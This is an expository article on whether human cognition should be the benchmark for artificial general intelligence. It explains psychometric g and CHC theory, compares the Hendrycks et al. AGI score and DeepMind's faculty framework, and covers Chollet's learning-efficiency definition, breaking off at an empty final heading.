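# Human Cognition as a Standard for General Intelligence in AI

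## General intelligence and how it is measured in people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow ability. A chess program can only play chess, while a person can learn chess, keep accounts, comfort a friend and find the way home. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should be the standard for machines because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". It scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on abilities that psychologists have identified in people. Other researchers would rather measure how efficiently a system learns, or how well it reaches goals in any environment, and some doubt that any single standard will do. The dispute is easier to follow with some knowledge of how psychologists came to speak of general intelligence in people.

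The term AGI does not settle the question, because it has never had one agreed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently coined the term as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book describes AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this description does not mention people, so the disagreement over the standard is about as old as the term. Since then writers have used "AGI" loosely for all sorts of highly capable systems.

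### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in unrelated school subjects and found that they all correlated positively. A correlation of 0 means that scores on two tests have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they line up perfectly. In Spearman's table, classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and music correlated at 0.51. Researchers have since found that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests are very different. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, describes this as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

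Suppose that a large group of people take three tests, with these (invented) correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Factor analysis is a method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. The simplest version has a single factor, which Spearman called *g*. Assume that every person has some standing on *g*, and that each test score is a mixture:

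score = loading × *g* + remainder

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. The remainder is everything specific to that test, including luck, and is unrelated to *g* and to the remainders of the other tests. Two tests can therefore correlate only through *g*, and with all scores on a common scale, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The three correlations in the table thus give three equations for the three unknown loadings. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The loadings for arithmetic and pattern puzzles are 0.7 and 0.6, and multiplying the three loadings in pairs reproduces the correlations in the table.

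Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that *g* accounts for. In this example, the shares are 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for the puzzles. These figures are invented, but they fall within the 30 to 70% range that Kyllonen gives for real tests in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter for the OECD.

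With only three tests, one can find three loadings that fit most sets of positive correlations, so a good fit proves little. Four tests have six correlations but still only four loadings, so a single factor may fail to fit them. It requires, for instance, that r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₂₃ × r₁₄, where r₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3. Real data often broke this rule because some pairs of tests correlated more highly than *g* alone would predict. For example, a reading test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56 with the vocabulary test above. If the correlation is actually 0.75, the two tests have something in common besides *g*, presumably verbal ability. Psychologists therefore added further factors, each covering a family of similar tests.

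None of this arithmetic reveals what *g* is. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast two ways of reading a factor. Take a set of mediocre thermometers, read them all in many places, and run a factor analysis on the readings. The factor that comes out is temperature, a real quantity that causes every reading. An economic index is also one number that summarises many, but it causes none of them. Is *g* like temperature or like the index? After a century of research psychologists have no agreed answer, and there are at least two explanations of the correlations that do without a single cause:

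- On the sampling theory, any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap makes the scores correlate.
- On the mutualism theory, abilities help one another to grow during childhood, as language helps reasoning and reasoning helps language. In the model that van der Maas and colleagues describe, the limits on a person's separate abilities are unrelated to one another at the start, and positive correlations between the abilities emerge anyway.

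Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain with sampling theory. One objection to mutualism is that the *g* factor already looks stable at age three, though defenders of mutualism dispute the reasoning. Test scores alone may not be enough to decide between explanations of *g*. In the simplest case, where every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

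### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical map of human abilities with three levels:

- At the top is the general factor, *g*.
- Below it are eight to ten broad abilities. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve problems of an unfamiliar kind, is one of them. Others cover acquired knowledge, memory, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.
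- At the bottom are 80 or so narrow abilities. Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a set of cases, belongs under fluid reasoning, and a test of it might ask for the next number after 2, 6 and 18.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model rests on a large body of data and a good deal of judgement. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test correlations from almost a century of research and published the result in 1993. Kyllonen notes that Carroll merged the findings mainly by using his own informed but subjective view of which tests overlapped in content.

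Cattell, Horn and Carroll never agreed on a joint theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the common Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) label with Horn and Carroll in 1999, for practical reasons related to test publishing. McGrew, who worked with both men for many years, compares the arrangement to an arranged marriage and reports that neither was happy with what the label came to suggest. Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction and not a real ability. Carroll defended it as a possible sign of something biological, though he conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural.

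Other psychologists object to the content of CHC theory as well as its name. Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) set out their challenges to it in a special issue of the journal *Applied Measurement in Education*, and Kyllonen summarises the criticisms in that issue. One is that CHC contains more abilities than the evidence justifies. Another is that its users stress the broad abilities although the general factor often accounts for more of a person's score. Some of the boundaries also look arbitrary. For example, recalling a fact and producing a new idea fall under one retrieval ability, although only the second has much to do with creativity.

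CHC theory has also been criticized as circular, because Woodcock and his co-authors used it to design a commercial test battery and researchers then used results from that battery to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on the battery, accepts that this was a fair criticism in the early years but considers it moot today. He cites a later analysis of more than 3,900 people and six batteries, which supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is a good answer to the claim that the structure exists only in one publisher's tests, but a weaker answer to Wendy Johnson, who helped to build a rival model. Kyllonen quotes her remark that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", which means that the analysis cannot find an ability if nobody has written a test for it.

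Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and cite Canivez and Youngstrom, among others, on its limitations. A general factor with some eight to ten broad factors beneath it has wide support as a description of how people's test scores correlate. The exact list of broad factors has much less support, as does the idea that each one corresponds to a distinct part of the mind.

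### Differences between people and abilities that all people share

"Human intelligence" can mean two things, which psychologists have long studied in separate branches of their field. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, studies why some people score higher than others. Cognitive science studies what people have in common, such as how they add two numbers or follow a conversation. Van der Maas and colleagues take this division from Lee Cronbach, who described it in 1957, and think it has hardly narrowed since. They point out that fully explaining either the differences or the common abilities may leave the other unexplained. A perfect account of how people do arithmetic need not explain why some do it better, and knowing that practice separates strong chess players from weak ones explains almost nothing about how a person picks a move.

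The *g* factor describes differences between people. A person's *g* score is relative, as being tall is, so it has no meaning without other people to compare with. One general factor can model the differences in test scores, but Van der Maas and colleagues call it a famous mistake to conclude from this that the brain contains one general intelligence module. Similarly, acceleration, braking and comfort probably correlate across all the cars on sale, because expensive cars tend to be better at everything, but no single part of a car produces all three. The same caution applies to studies that look for a general factor across a population of AI models.

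An ability on which people do not vary produces no factor. A correlation expresses how two sets of scores vary together, so it cannot be calculated if everyone gets the same score on one of the tests. One of the sample questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Practically every healthy adult knows the answer, so the question does not distinguish between adults, and a factor analysis of a thousand such questions would find no factor. This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use a map like CHC as a checklist for machines, because a mind that did not know such things would be in serious trouble.

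So a taxonomy based on how people differ may leave out abilities so basic that everyone has them. It can still include some of them, because people do vary in memory and eyesight, and test authors can add easy items, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. This gap is one reason to start from cognitive science instead, as Burnell and colleagues do with a taxonomy that draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. But they admit that cognitive scientists have not settled how the mind divides up either.

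### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems has poor construct validity for a pupil who calculates well but has only just begun to learn the language of the exam, because the pupil's low mark reflects reading more than mathematics. Scores can also overstate ability. Kyllonen describes teaching to the test, where pupils practise the incidental features of one particular exam and their marks rise but their ability does not. The usual sign of such errors is a score out of line with the same person's scores on related tests.

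Some psychologists want a stricter definition of validity. Van der Maas and colleagues cite Borsboom and colleagues' definition, under which a test validly measures an attribute only if variation in the attribute causes variation in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because a change in temperature changes the reading, but a questionnaire that asks people how conscientious they are hardly meets it.

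A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of the ability it measures have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a test can work well within each group and still mislead when used to compare the groups. For example, a British spelling test that includes "colour", "centre" and "travelling" may rank pupils well within Britain and within the United States. But an American who spells as well as a British pupil will lose marks on those words, so the gap in average scores will look like a gap in spelling ability.

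Psychologists look for such problems one question at a time. They compare pupils from both countries who did equally well on the rest of the test, and check whether one group still does worse on "colour". They need answers to the individual questions from many people in each group, because they can't detect the problem from two average scores.

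## The case for human cognition as the standard

People keep changing their minds about what an AI system must do to count as AGI. When a system masters a task that seemed to need a human mind, many decide that the task never needed general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object to this "constantly moving goalpost" and try to set a fixed standard. They list the mental abilities of an educated adult, test an AI system on each one, and add up how much of the list it covers.

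### Why start from people

Psychologists disagree about what general intelligence is, but hardly anyone denies that humans have it. This makes a human adult a useful reference point for deciding how broad a system's abilities must be to count as general. A system might be able to prove theorems but not remember yesterday's conversation. Whether to call it general would be a matter of taste without a reference point, but comparing it with ordinary adults at least makes clear that it lacks something they have.

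Psychologists have also spent more than a century learning to test one ability at a time, which helps when finding out why a system fails. Suppose an AI system watches a film and gets the plot wrong. Following a film takes vision, hearing and memory, and the fault could lie in any of them. Asking about more films won't show which, but testing each ability separately might.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss AI results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test in which the test-taker works out which piece completes a visual pattern. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.) AI models in 2025 did worse than most people when given the images. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models had good enough reasoning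 but poor visual perception. That is probably right, although a written description also makes the reasoning somewhat easier, because its writer has already picked out the shapes and features that matter.

A single average can hide missing abilities. A system that scores 70 on each of ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 on seven and 0 on three, but the second lacks three abilities entirely. Supporters of the human standard therefore want a cognitive profile, which gives a separate result for each ability.

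Human cognition is also a practical standard, because people designed most jobs, forms and instructions for other people. A system that lacks a common human ability will presumably have trouble with some of them. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any ability on their list will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long tasks. They think there are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show it.

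### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth, and proficiency means depth. The comparison is with one adult, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of doctors, lawyers and engineers. The definition covers only the mind, so it excludes touch and movement. It also excludes economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

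They turn the definition into ten domains, which they adapt from CHC theory. (McGrew is among the paper's 33 authors.) Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and a system with 100% is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
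| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding texts, writing, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
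| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly from memory without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Its summary table listed working memory as 5%, although the detailed scores for that domain add up to 4%.

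GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. A third of the gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Scores in three domains did not change. In long-term memory storage, both models scored 0 on everything, including recalling an address the user gave earlier in the day. In memory retrieval, both earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. In speed, both earned points only for reading, writing and simple sums.

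Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile jagged because it combines very high and very low abilities, which a total of 57% would not show. They think the high scores are in areas where a model can draw on huge amounts of training data, and the low scores are in more basic cognitive functions, above all memory.

#### How the grading works

Most AI benchmarks are fixed datasets. A developer runs a model on a few thousand stored questions, and a program counts the right answers. This is easy to do, but a model can do well because its training data included the questions or something close to them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead specify tasks, such as proofreading a document of several pages. Anyone can test this by adding typos to a new document and checking whether the model finds them.

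They still use datasets as evidence for some tasks. To earn the two points for common sense, a model has to score more than 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and more than 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements. They usually treat such results as necessary but not sufficient. For science they use Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils can take for university credit. A model earns both science points if it gets the top mark in two of the three subjects, physics, chemistry and biology, and still does well when the examiner rewords the questions or otherwise checks for memorised answers.

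Grading by task should stay useful longer than grading by dataset, because graders can switch to the best tests available. But it relies more on the grader's judgment, so two people could test the same model and reach different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that others can publish their own estimates and readers can judge whether the grading was reasonable. The pass marks also create sudden jumps in the score, since a model gets no points for common sense with 84% on PIQA but may get both points with 86%.

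#### Would a well-educated adult score 100%?

Many well-educated adults probably could not get full marks twenty years after leaving school. Full marks require calculus, as well as exam results in science, social science and history that about a fifth of the pupils who sit those exams achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a score of 100% as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area on the list.

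Some of the points don't fit humans. Three of the ten points for visual processing are for generating images and short videos. One of the sample requests is for a video of somebody typing, which no adult can produce without a camera or a computer. Burnell and colleagues name built-in image generation as an ability that AI systems have and humans lack.

So a system could match a typical educated adult and still fall short of 100%. It is hard to say how far short without giving the same tasks to a large group of adults. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

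#### Scores since 2025

The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. Newer models are much stronger, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has tested later models in other ways. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in the center's separate rankings for text and vision.

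The public argument about AGI has also mostly moved to other tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. Much of the dispute that followed was about the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar environments, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A new AGI score would be useful because it would show whether the old gaps in memory and perception have closed.

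### How much the total depends on the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain 10% because they wanted to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. It is easy to check how much this matters. Write each domain score as a fraction of full marks, so that GPT-5's 7% for reasoning becomes 0.7. With equal weights, the total is

10 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 57.

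Now suppose that someone cares more about office work and gives 60% of the weight to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Each of these four now counts for 15%, and the other six share the remaining 40%, which is 6⅔% each. GPT-5's fractions add up to 3.6 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, so the total is

15 × 3.6 + 6⅔ × 2.1 = 54 + 14 = 68.

Someone who thinks memory and perception matter more might give the same four domains only 20% of the weight, which would lower the total to 46.

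All these totals are sums, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten fractions together and takes the tenth root, reduces this compensation, and a single zero makes the result zero. An even stricter rule is to use only the lowest of the ten scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| 60% on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 33% | 68% |
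| 20% on those four domains | 21% | 46% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain only | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. On that view, their summed score is a strange measure, because high scores on other abilities can offset a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage, yet have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They therefore warn that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the profile of individual scores alongside it.

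But the harsher rules have their own problems. The lowest score is a poor measure of progress because it rates GPT-5 no higher than GPT-4. The geometric mean is erratic near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its result would have jumped from 0 to 49%. Adding the scores at least ensures that a small improvement raises the total by a small amount.

Two results do not depend on the rule. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks in every domain gets 100% on every row of the table, so the definition of AGI does not depend on the weights. However, any statement about how far along a system is does depend on them. Khoja and Hiscott's article includes the line "we're already halfway to AGI", which fits the 46% and the 57% in the table but not the 68% or the zeros.

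Even with equal weights for domains, some abilities count more than others. Sight and hearing officially count for 20% of the score, but eight of the ten points for working memory also require a system to handle images or sound. A system that works only with text therefore loses at least 28 points, which partly explains GPT-4's low score. The overlap comes from the nature of the tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests draw on several abilities at once, but it means that a system can lose points several times for one weakness.

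The distance in points also says little about the work that remains. Khoja and Hiscott went through GPT-5's missing points and asked what kind of advance each would take. They expected ordinary research and engineering to be enough for most of them:

- On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, scored 43.8%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%.
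- On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are around it, GPT-4o got 38.8% and GPT-5 got 59.7%, still below the human average.
- GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often, which suggested that the problem was solvable.

Progress was much slower on IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models in 2025 did only slightly better than guessing, though Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering might fix this.

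The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought would take a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident. But a system could score just above 95% while missing almost half of the points for memory storage, so his forecast could come true without that problem being fully solved.

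### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a group at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published a different way to compare AI systems with people. It also has ten parts, which they call faculties, but they took them from cognitive science instead of CHC theory. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text and actions.
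- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** keeping information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, for example how likely one's answer is to be right.
- **Executive functions:** planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response.

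The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, meaning they use several basic faculties together. Negotiating a price, for example, takes perception, memory and reasoning, as well as some grasp of what the other person wants.

Several of these count for little in the AGI score. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is worth two points there, under reasoning. The DeepMind framework places it under social cognition, along with cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. The framework also includes abilities that are easy to overlook, such as remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop, or discarding outdated information.

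#### From tests to a profile

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages:

1. **Test the AI system.** The tasks should target particular faculties and vary in difficulty and format. Ideally they should also be private, so that no system can have trained on the answers, and an independent body should check them.
2. **Test people on the same tasks.** The people should get the same instructions, examples and tools as the system. They should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.
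3. **Build the profile.** For each faculty, work out the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

The choice of people to compare AI with is a compromise. A wide sample shows the full range of human ability, but real work often relies on knowledge people gain through school and adult life. The resulting standard is lower than the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues, and clearer because it refers to a group researchers can recruit and test.

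Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is a much higher standard than matching an average person, because most people in the sample would fall short of it in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People's abilities tend to correlate positively, which raises that share, but if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 (and scores followed a bell curve), it would still be only about one in eleven. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would be far beyond almost any individual.

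Percentiles are good at revealing that a system lacks something nearly everyone has, but they are a poor measure of how much it lacks. Suppose that nearly all adults score between 96 and 100 on a test of basic common sense. A system that scores 95 would rank at the very bottom, although it got nearly everything right. On a harder test, where people's scores range from 20 to 90, a system that scores 55 might rank in the middle.

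Researchers also need a way to combine the tasks within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and a more complex statistical model, and leave the choice open. They also recommend reporting the uncertainty of each result, since an AI system can do well on a task once and badly the next time. Researchers don't have to weigh memory against attention, because the faculties aren't combined into a total score, but they still have to decide how much each kind of memory counts within memory, and that weighting could hide a serious gap. For example, the memory faculty includes knowledge of the world, where AI models are very strong. A model could do well on memory overall even if it forgot every conversation, and the weakness would show only in the separate results for kinds of memory or, perhaps, under learning.

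#### What a system does, and how it does it

Burnell and colleagues consider what a system can do, not how it does it. For memory, they ask how well the system keeps track of information over time. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, as psychologists usually do, because these are mechanisms of the human brain and a machine might work differently. Hendrycks and colleagues do make this division, with one domain for working memory and two for long-term memory, and so build more of the human mind's structure into their test.

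The two frameworks also treat speed differently. For Hendrycks and colleagues it is one of the ten domains, worth as much as reasoning. Testing speed makes sense for people, who can't swap their nervous systems for faster ones, but an AI model could gain points just by running on a faster computer. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly a matter of thinking well, but because it also depends on hardware and network connections, they leave it out of the ten faculties and recommend measuring it across all of them. This seems the better solution, because slow responses can make a system fail even when the only problem is its hardware. For example, a self-driving car with a slow chip might recognise a child on the road too late.

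| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | A well-educated adult, mostly through set tasks and pass marks | A tested sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Weights | 10% for each domain | None between faculties |
| Speed | One of the ten domains | Measured separately, for every faculty |
| Result | A total out of 100%, with a profile | A profile of ten percentiles |
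| Real systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None in the paper |

The last row shows a serious limitation of the DeepMind framework. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with three imaginary systems because good tests do not yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. When they announced the paper, they said the gaps in testing were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and they opened a public competition to fill them. Hendrycks and colleagues have a cruder method, but they have applied it to real systems.

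### The charge of anthropocentrism

Both frameworks are open to the charge that they are anthropocentric, meaning that they take human traits as the standard for all minds. An AI system might be able to learn almost anything and still lack some human ability, simply because it works in another way. To judge the charge, it helps to separate two claims:

- Any AI system that has all the abilities on the list is generally intelligent.
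- Any AI system that is generally intelligent has all the abilities on the list.

Humans are good evidence that these abilities are enough for general intelligence, since humans have roughly these abilities and are generally intelligent. But a single example can't show that every item on the list is necessary. Someone whose only example of a vehicle was a car could reasonably say that anything with an engine, four wheels and a steering wheel is a vehicle, but would be wrong to conclude that a boat is not one.

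Even some people are counterexamples to the second claim. On the AGI score, a well-educated adult who is blind would lose all ten points for visual processing and at least four for visual working memory. The total could not exceed 86%, yet nobody would say that this person lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a machine, too, may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each one probably helps.

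The charge also applies to what counts as one mind. A person has one body and one brain, so it is fairly clear that a notebook is not part of the person. An AI system might consist of a hundred small programs that exchange messages, share a database and can do little alone. It is less clear whether a tester should count that database as part of the system's memory or disconnect it before the test. Hendrycks and colleagues regard external search as a workaround for poor memory, but they let GPT-5 decide whether to reason at length before answering, which someone could equally call a workaround for poor reasoning. Their distinction between a mind and its aids is plausible for people, but they need a further argument to apply it to machines.

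Some items on the list are even more parochial. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures. In one, the system hears the start of "White Christmas" and must supply the next word. They leave out motor skills because they want to test the mind, yet one speed test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. These problems are minor, since each affects a point or two at most, and other graders could replace the examples.

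Defenders of the definition can reply to the main charge that it covers only human-level AI. A test for professional drivers doesn't need to cover other ways of getting around. Likewise, a tester who wants to find out whether a machine has the abilities of a human adult needs a list of human abilities. On this reading, the second claim isn't part of the definition, and a strange but powerful AI system could be something other than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat AGI as the only threshold that matters. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including systems that can engineer a pandemic and systems that can carry out AI research without people.

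This reply works, but it concedes more than it seems to. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is "about human-level AI", but they say this to distinguish AGI from economically valuable AI, and they don't discuss minds unlike ours there. Elsewhere they go further, calling humans the only existing example of general intelligence and treating anything below 100% as a gap that remains before AGI. This assumes that a general intelligence needs everything on the list. Burnell and colleagues make the more careful claim that a system which lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of *human* intelligence, which is true almost by definition.

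Burnell and colleagues also expect the list to change, because some parts of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant to machines and AI systems already have abilities that people lack. Their examples are image generation and perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Text is a borderline case, since people have to see or touch written words, whereas a language model receives them directly as numerical codes. The taxonomy includes this way of taking in text although humans have no direct equivalent, and it requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. This is a sensible approach because it compares results and doesn't require the machine to take in words as people do. It works less well for LiDAR, since there is no human performance to compare it with.

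On the modest reading, GPT-5's 57% is an estimate of how many of an educated adult's abilities it had in 2025, based on one choice of tasks and weights. It doesn't measure how close GPT-5 was to a general intelligence of some other kind. Defenders of the human standard can still argue that a missing human ability matters in practice, because AI systems have to work in a world that people built for themselves. But that claim is about how systems perform in real work, and Burnell and colleagues admit that the evidence for it is not yet available.

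## The case for learning efficiency as the standard

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the AGI score after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A student who did equally well would have needed some textbooks and a few years of lessons. The AGI score rates the two equally because it measures only what a system can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill alone is not a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

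### How to buy skill

Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, without making a system any more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ puzzle and writes it into a program, the program will solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Another way is to add data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and copy the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough examples it could play very well, but it still couldn't play a different game.

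Chess is the best-known case. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because people need them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, a method that was of little use for anything except similar board games.

Chollet therefore has an answer to the complaint about moving goalposts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. We can't infer this about a machine that acquired its skill in another way. On this view, people who stopped treating chess as a sign of machine intelligence after 1997 were correcting a mistake.

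### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet turns the idea into a formula. It averages over a range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones we value more. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. The other three terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures against the solution, the shortest program that does the task well enough.

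- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts on the task. Anything that a language model picked up in training counts as a prior if it is relevant to the task.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises. A slow learner that needs to see the same example ten times has to count it each time, while a fast learner counts it once.
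- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has the system's priors and the simplest program that succeeds in practice. If that simplest program also succeeds in the final test, the difficulty is zero.

Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious of the three. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that the number −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that only positive numbers are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores the old examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets this right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. A system does better on this task if it prepares for more than the examples it has already seen.

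Now suppose that two systems learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well (the numbers are invented):

| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| **Result** | **0.45** | **0.09** |

They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but the quick learner is five times as efficient. A system that starts with nine tenths of the solution built in needs hardly any practice, say 0.1, so its priors and experience also add up to 1. But it has at most a tenth of the solution left to learn, so its generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.1 and its result can't exceed 0.09.

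Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet recommends the simpler approach of giving the same unfamiliar tasks to systems that start with similar knowledge, and seeing which of them needs less experience to reach a given level of skill.

Even a perfect version of this measure would leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. An old doctor may be slow to learn new software but brilliant at diagnosing rare diseases, and most of us would call the diagnoses intelligent. CHC theory includes acquired knowledge for the same reason. Chollet, who doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one,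 wants it to steer research towards systems that can cope with situations their developers did not foresee.

### Why Chollet keeps a human reference

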